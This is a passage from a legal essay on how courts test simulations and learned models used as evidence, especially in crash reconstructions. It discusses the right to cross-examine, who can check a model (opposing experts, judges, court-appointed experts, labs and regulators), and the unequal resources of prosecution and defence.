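The claimants in *Benavides* argued that Autopilot should have done more to warn the driver or slow the car. To simulate an earlier warning, an expert has to know what the car had detected, and when. Without a record of this, the expert would have to guess when the warning could have sounded, and a manufacturer that had the record could dismiss the guess as speculation. The claimants avoided this problem because the car's computer had survived the crash and they could pay people who knew how to read it.

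### The right to cross-examine

In American criminal trials, though not in civil lawsuits, the Sixth Amendment gives the accused the right to confront the witnesses against him, mainly by cross-examining them. Wakefield argued that the real witness against him was TrueAllele's source code. The majority agreed that the program's report was testimonial, because Cybergenetics had prepared it for his prosecution, but held that the code "is not an entity that can be cross-examined" and that his opportunity to question Perlin was enough. Wakefield's lawyer, Hug (2022), asked the US Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether the Sixth Amendment requires disclosure of the source code. The Court has not decided that question.

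Perlin was an unusually good witness to question in place of his program, because he had developed it and understood its settings. A police reconstructionist who uses someone else's learned model of a driver would be a poor substitute for that model. He could tell the defence why he chose a friction value, but not why the simulated driver waited 1.5 seconds before braking.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), prosecutors called an expert to testify about drug tests that a different analyst had carried out. The Supreme Court held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support his own opinion, he is presenting them as true. If the statements are testimonial, the accused has a right to cross-examine the analyst.

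Suppose an officer measures the skid marks at a fatal crash, chooses the inputs, runs the simulation and then retires. If her notes are testimonial, her replacement could not tell jurors what she had recorded. He could rerun the program with settings he chose himself, but he would still depend on her measurements. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether *Smith* also stops an expert from relying on such statements without repeating them, though most seem to think it does. If they are right, prosecutors will sometimes need the first officer to testify.

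### Who could do the checking

The opponent's expert has the strongest reason to look for mistakes and knows which ones would matter to the case. But jurors may suspect bias because the opponent is paying the expert, and an expert in tyres may know no more about machine-learning models than the expert who made the reconstruction.

A judge is neutral but can seldom do more than ask questions. In *Jensen*, the Utah cyclist case, the judge could question the reconstructionist about his method but could hardly have tested his software herself. A judge can still order the proponent to rerun the simulation with the other side's figures. This takes little technical knowledge and may reveal more than another hour of testimony.

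Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an American judge can also appoint an expert. Both sides may question that expert and still call their own experts. In most civil cases the judge decides how the parties share the cost. Judges rarely use this power, partly because American lawyers expect to choose and present their own evidence. A court-appointed expert would suit a dispute over a model, because a neutral engineer could examine confidential material without passing it to either side, and could show the court the model's results under each side's assumptions.

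In German civil cases, the court normally chooses the expert and directs the work. If the parties dispute the facts, the court tells the expert which facts to assume. This suits counterfactuals well, since the judge can decide that the simulated driver should begin to react when the children came into view, and the expert can calculate what would have happened next. The court can demand the expert's working documents, the parties can question the expert, and a judge who finds the report inadequate can order another.

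The weakness of the German system is that a single report carries great weight. If the court's expert uses a learned model he doesn't understand, the judge won't see a rival film that could reveal the problem. A party can hire a private expert to criticise the report, but only the court's expert has official standing, and the private expert may not have access to the same model.

Independent laboratories can test a program before a dispute arises. The New York State Police laboratory ran two validation studies of TrueAllele on DNA mixtures from up to four people, and a state commission approved the program for casework. Crash simulators don't seem to need comparable approval. A tester may be only partly independent. Of the 36 validation studies of TrueAllele that Heimdahl and Matthews counted in *Pickett*, 35 involved either current or former staff of the company that sells it or law enforcement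 agencies. A police laboratory has no stake in selling the program, but it works for the side that uses it.

Government accident investigators often have the best access. The National Transportation Safety Board can examine a vehicle and demand a company's records, and it has no client. Federal law forbids using the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but courts generally admit its investigators' factual reports. The board also chooses what to investigate, and it doesn't investigate most road accidents. A regulator may obtain simulations that the public can't see, as NHTSA did when it questioned Waymo about the Santa Monica collision.

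That leaves the developer, who knows the model best and has the most to lose if it is wrong. A developer's evidence may be essential for understanding how a model works, but it is weak support for the claim that the model works well. Waymo used its own model to compare its car with a human driver. In *Pickett*, Perlin told the court about more than thirty validation studies and publications, and the judges remarked that his statement left out his own part in them.

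### Unequal means

In *Serge*, the Pennsylvania murder case, the prosecution's fifteen-second animation cost between $10,000 and $20,000, while the defendant's entire publicly funded defence was capped at $10,000. He argued on appeal that this was unfair. The argument could not help him because he had not raised it at trial, but the judges discussed it anyway in their opinions (FindLaw, *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Michael Serge*).

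The majority held that the state has no duty to pay for a defendant's animation. A trial judge may still consider the difference in means between the two sides when deciding whether the prosecution's animation is unfairly prejudicial. Chief Justice Cappy thought judges would often have to fund a defence animation. Justice Castille suggested that the wisest course might be to exclude the prosecution's animation if the defence could not afford an equivalent. He also doubted that this one had been worth the money, since diagrams would have done as well. Justice Eakin objected to the whole discussion because, in his view, admissibility depends on relevance, and a defendant who needs an expert can ask the court for one under the existing rules.

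Eakin is right that a defendant's poverty doesn't make a film less accurate, but jurors can judge its accuracy only if someone is able to challenge it. A judge weighing the risk of misleading them should therefore consider whether anyone will. The majority similarly said in a footnote that if the defendant can't afford to examine the method behind a film, and this would cause undue prejudice, the judge may either exclude the film or provide the money. It added that the concern is greater with a simulation, because its result depends on the program.

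The majority also expected the problem to shrink as animations became cheaper. They have become much cheaper, and a defendant today might make one with an online service for a few dollars. But checking a simulation still takes an engineer many hours, and the learned model may require a second specialist. Jurors would not learn from the defendant's animation what was wrong with the prosecution's, and the judge might well exclude the defendant's if nobody had tested the service that made it.

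Money to rerun the prosecution's model would usually help a poor defendant more than money to make a rival film. If the prosecution has to supply a working copy of the model with the inputs already loaded, a defence engineer may need only a day or two to test whether a slower reaction or a wetter road changes the result. If she first has to rebuild the scene and buy the software, she could use up a fund the size of Serge's before testing anything.
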